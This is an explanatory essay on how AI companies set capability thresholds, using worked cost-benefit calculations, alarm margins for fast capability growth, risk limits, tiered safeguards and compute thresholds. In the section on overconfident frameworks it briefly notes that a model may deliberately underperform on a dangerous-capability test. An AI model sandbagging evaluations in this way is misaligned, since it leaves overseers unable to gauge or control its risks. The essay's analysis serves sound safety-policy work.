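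A company has to decide whether to train an AI model further, use it internally, share it with a few partners, or release it to everyone, and these decisions involve different risks. Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model's abilities would have been the same either way, but limited access gave those companies a chance to repair flaws before attackers found them. A single "dangerous" level would have required the same decision for the selected companies and the public.

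### Why an age limit is hard to dispute

The age of majority works as a threshold mainly because age is easy to check. A court can establish that a defendant is 17 without assessing his self-restraint, and two courts with the same birth certificate will agree. Lawmakers accept a crude proxy for maturity in exchange for this certainty. They also keep control of the limit, so the people it binds cannot change it. The age limit for the death penalty changed only after 16 years, in a published judgment whose reasons anyone could criticise.

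Most company thresholds have neither advantage. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collects complaints that many are too vague to trigger anything reliably. One is that reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon means. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. Speed limits and age limits meet this standard, although neither marks a real boundary.

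Companies can agree on a threshold without having found a real boundary. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), six companies had adopted slight variations on the same biology threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with little expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. But they left "significantly" to judgement and measured the help against different baselines. OpenAI compared a model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever was currently available to the public.

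Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 4% with today's tools and 8% with a new model. The new model increases the chance eightfold compared with the 2021 tools but only doubles it compared with today's. If evaluators update the baseline every year, each new model may seem to add little while the total danger keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum notes this problem but also thinks a fixed baseline may become outdated.

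Even with a real boundary, evaluators would have to detect it with imperfect tests, and a company could still set its threshold somewhere else. But outsiders could check the company's threshold against the boundary. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence of a crossed threshold to persuade governments to act, and a sharp, visible change would have been more persuasive than a gradual one.

### Where to draw a line on a smooth curve

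A calculation is the easiest way to assess the claim that a line on a continuum must be arbitrary. Let H be the expected harm from a model over the next year, which is the sum of each bad outcome's probability times its severity. Suppose H rises smoothly as models improve. A set of safeguards imposes a burden of 20 units, including the inconvenience to honest users, and removes 80% of the harm.

Without the safeguards, the total cost to society is H. With them, it is 20 + 0.2H. The two are equal when 0.8H = 20, or H = 25, so the safeguards lower the total cost when H exceeds 25.

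| Expected harm (H) | Total without safeguards | Total with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 22 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 30 | 30 | 26 |
| 100 | 100 | 40 |

There is a good reason to draw the line at 25, even though nothing special happens to the model there. The reason depends on the safeguards as much as on the model, because the line is the cost of the safeguards divided by the share of harm they remove. Safeguards that cost 20 and remove 80% of the harm put it at 25. If engineers cut the cost to 12, the line falls to 15, and if the safeguards cost 40, it rises to 50. If they still cost 20 but attackers learn to evade them, so that they remove only half the harm, the line rises to 40.

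Small errors in setting the threshold make little difference. A company that waits until H reaches 30 is never more than 4 units worse off, while one that waits until 100 is 60 units worse off by the end. So there is little point in arguing about whether a model is at 24 or 26, though the difference between 25 and 100 matters a great deal. If harm rises smoothly, the similarity between neighbouring models is a reason to worry less about exactly where the threshold is.

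A company may still choose the wrong threshold if it pays for the safeguards while other people suffer most of the harm. If only a fifth of the harm falls on the company, the safeguards save it 0.8 × 0.2H, and it gains from them only when H exceeds 125. This mismatch is a better reason for outside oversight than the absence of a real boundary. When a company moves its threshold, outsiders can also use the calculation to ask whether the cost, the effectiveness of the safeguards or the estimate of harm has changed, and what evidence the company has.

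### What a jump would change

A sudden jump in capabilities would give a company less warning before it reached the point at which safeguards become worthwhile, but it would not move that point.

Suppose a test puts H at 10. If H will stay there until the next test, safeguards that cost 20 and save 8 are a waste. But if H has a probability p of jumping to 100 soon after the test, the expected saving is 0.8 × (10(1 − p) + 100p), or 8 + 72p. This exceeds 20 when p is more than one in six. A company that thinks a jump is that likely should therefore adopt the safeguards while H is still well below the line, even though they will usually turn out to have been unnecessary.

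Smooth growth requires a margin as well, because time passes between tests. If an ability doubles every four months and tests come every six months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, from one test to the next. A company that wants to act before the threshold has to raise the alarm at about 35% of it. If harm is proportional to ability, an alarm for the line at 25 should sound at about 9. Safeguards that take time to build require a wider margin:

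| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Alarm, as share of threshold | Alarm if safeguards take 3 more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 55% | 41% |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 35% | 21% |
| 3 months | 4-fold | 25% | 13% |

These doubling times span recent estimates for AI time horizons, but a dangerous ability may grow at a different rate. The percentages also make sense only on a scale where twice the score means twice the ability. Anthropic's first policy avoided that problem by defining its margin as a sixfold increase in effective compute. At the ninefold yearly growth that the company later described as normal, that margin lasts about ten months, or about five at twice that pace.

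A company can use past surprises to estimate how much margin to leave for jumps. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. If an ability normally doubles every four months, seven months of extra progress multiplies it by about 3.4. To cover both a surprise of that size and a six-month gap between tests, the margin has to be about 9.5-fold, so the alarm should sound at little more than a tenth of the threshold. Deploying every safeguard that early would be expensive. It would often make more sense to start building the safeguards when the alarm sounds and to test more often from then on.

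People outside the company face jumps in capability even when progress inside it is smooth. If capability doubles every four months and the company releases a model every eight, each release is four times as capable as the last. A hospital defending its computers faces this fourfold increase all at once. The company can reduce the problem for itself by testing checkpoints, and for others by telling them what is coming or giving defenders early access.

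### Limits on risk

Companies and regulators could also limit the risk directly. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, though nobody thinks that flying changes in kind at that point. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use two limits like these and require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

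*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which takes these examples from other industries, recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then trace how a model could lead to harm and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where it estimates the risk would exceed that limit. The capability threshold would still be conventional, but its purpose would be clear.

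Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses a model to carry out a biological attack, and that 50 groups try each year. The model must then give each group no more than about a 1 in 500,000 chance of success. If 100 groups try, the permitted chance per group halves. How capable a model can safely be when a developer releases it therefore depends on how many groups would try to misuse it, which no test of the model can measure.

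This example also shows why companies do not rely on such limits. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten in either direction about each group's chance. The yearly risk would then be anywhere from 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, to 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit.

Koessler and colleagues still see advantages in setting limits on risk. A limit on expected deaths or economic damage can apply to both biology and cybersecurity, so a company would not accidentally tolerate far more danger in one than in the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk a model poses is acceptable. But it gives the company an incentive to produce low risk estimates. They therefore want these estimates, for now, to inform decisions but not determine them, and they think regulators would be the most legitimate choice to set the limits.

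### Graded safeguards and early warnings

A company can also make each threshold matter less by introducing safeguards one at a time. Suppose the package that costs 20 and removes 80% of the harm has three parts, whose effects simply add up:

| Safeguard | Cost | Share of original harm removed | Pays once H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of use | 2 | 20% | 10 |
| Filters on dangerous requests | 6 | 30% | 20 |
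| Access only for approved users | 12 | 30% | 40 |

With these separate thresholds, protection starts at 10 instead of 25, and honest users keep open access until 40. At H = 30, the total is 23 with the first two safeguards, 26 with the full package, and 30 with none. According to the Frontier Model Forum, several companies use such tiers to trigger measures well before the risk becomes intolerable.

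Grading would also ease Karnofsky's worry that a threshold can distort a company's judgement when crossing it would halt the company's main work. Staff have less reason to deny that a model has reached 20 if the only consequence is a better filter. But some safeguards are hard to apply in part. Protecting half the copies of a model's weights is of little use if thieves can take one of the others. More tiers also mean more boundaries for people to interpret.

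Early-warning thresholds need a sign that appears before the dangerous ability does. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies draw up a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills of a dangerous ability, so that every company tests for the same things. In Brainerd's measurement sequences, the later task contains the earlier one, so a model that fails the earlier task cannot yet do the later one. This makes the sequences good early warnings, even though they are poor evidence for stages. But evaluators cannot infer from the order how long the interval will be, and a model may acquire both skills between two tests.

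A list of components also has to cover every route to the harm. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that deep practical knowledge of biology, a strong general ability to learn new skills, and very good long-term planning might each be enough for a model to enable someone to develop an engineered pathogen. An evaluator who checked only for knowledge of biology could miss the danger from a model with one of the other two abilities.

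### Compute limits and regular reports

The closest thing in AI to an age limit is a limit on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A 2023 American executive order required developers to notify the government and share safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

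Compute is useful to lawmakers for much the same reasons as age. Developers can count it and estimate it before training begins, so a regulator knows in advance which models to examine. But the same amount of compute produces more ability every year, while a year of a child's life brings roughly the same growth as it did a decade ago. Suppose a threshold is set at 10^25 operations, and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. Two years later, a model as dangerous as one that first needed 10^25 operations will need only about a ninth of that, and the threshold will miss it. Harmless models may also cross the threshold as large training runs become common.

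Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer testing, and the Frontier Model Forum gives the same advice. Similarly, if children matured a little earlier each year, an age limit would be a poor final test of maturity, and lawmakers would have to keep lowering it.

Regular risk reports do not require a threshold. If a company must describe its models' risks every few months, it cannot avoid the subject by arguing that a model is just below a threshold. Reports can also cover dangers that fit no existing category. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show why outside readers matter. But a report does not commit the company to act on the risks it describes. Reports work better alongside thresholds than in place of them, because thresholds determine what must happen next and reports let outsiders examine the reasons for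 deciding whether a model has crossed one.

### The objection that the frameworks are overconfident

Collman and colleagues examined five companies' frameworks, in versions dated up to March 2025. None included a process for estimating the probability of catastrophe or specified how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. The article presents their own views. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

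They also object that companies treat tests as more conclusive than they are. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a failure may mean only that evaluators used poor prompts or that the model deliberately underperformed. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Collman and colleagues argue that this assumed no smaller increase, such as a factor of 1.5, could produce a dangerous jump, and that nobody knew whether this was true.

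Part of the objection would stand even if every ability grew smoothly. In the worked example, safeguards are worth adding once H exceeds 25, but 20% of the harm remains. If the model brings benefits worth 100 units, releasing it with safeguards is worthwhile only while 20 + 0.2H is less than 100, or H is below 400. Above 400, the company should not release it. A framework that specifies when to add safeguards but not when the remaining risk is too high omits this second threshold. Collman and colleagues suspect that an honest estimate would already put the risk above it.

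The best reply is that, as Koessler and colleagues argue, estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. If a company's experts put the chance of catastrophe anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, a rule that depends on the exact figure will mostly reward the company for choosing a low one. Capabilities are easier to test, so it makes sense to base the immediate decision on them. The frameworks have also changed since the article appeared, although they still rely mainly on capability thresholds.

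This is a good reason not to base a decision on a single number, but only a weak reason to keep the number private. Collman and colleagues want the uncertainty on record, including the chance that tests miss a dangerous ability, and the public would learn a good deal from a range of 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Publishing the range would also let everyone criticise the company's reasoning, as METR could after seeing Anthropic's private estimate of how much research had sped up.

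Companies can address the point about failed tests by adding safeguards as soon as they cannot rule an ability out, as Anthropic did in biology and OpenAI did with Astra. That rule protects people only from dangers that someone has thought to test for. For other dangers, a company has to rely on measures that don't depend on a list of abilities, such as releasing a model to a few users first, watching for unexpected behaviour, and keeping the means to withdraw the model.
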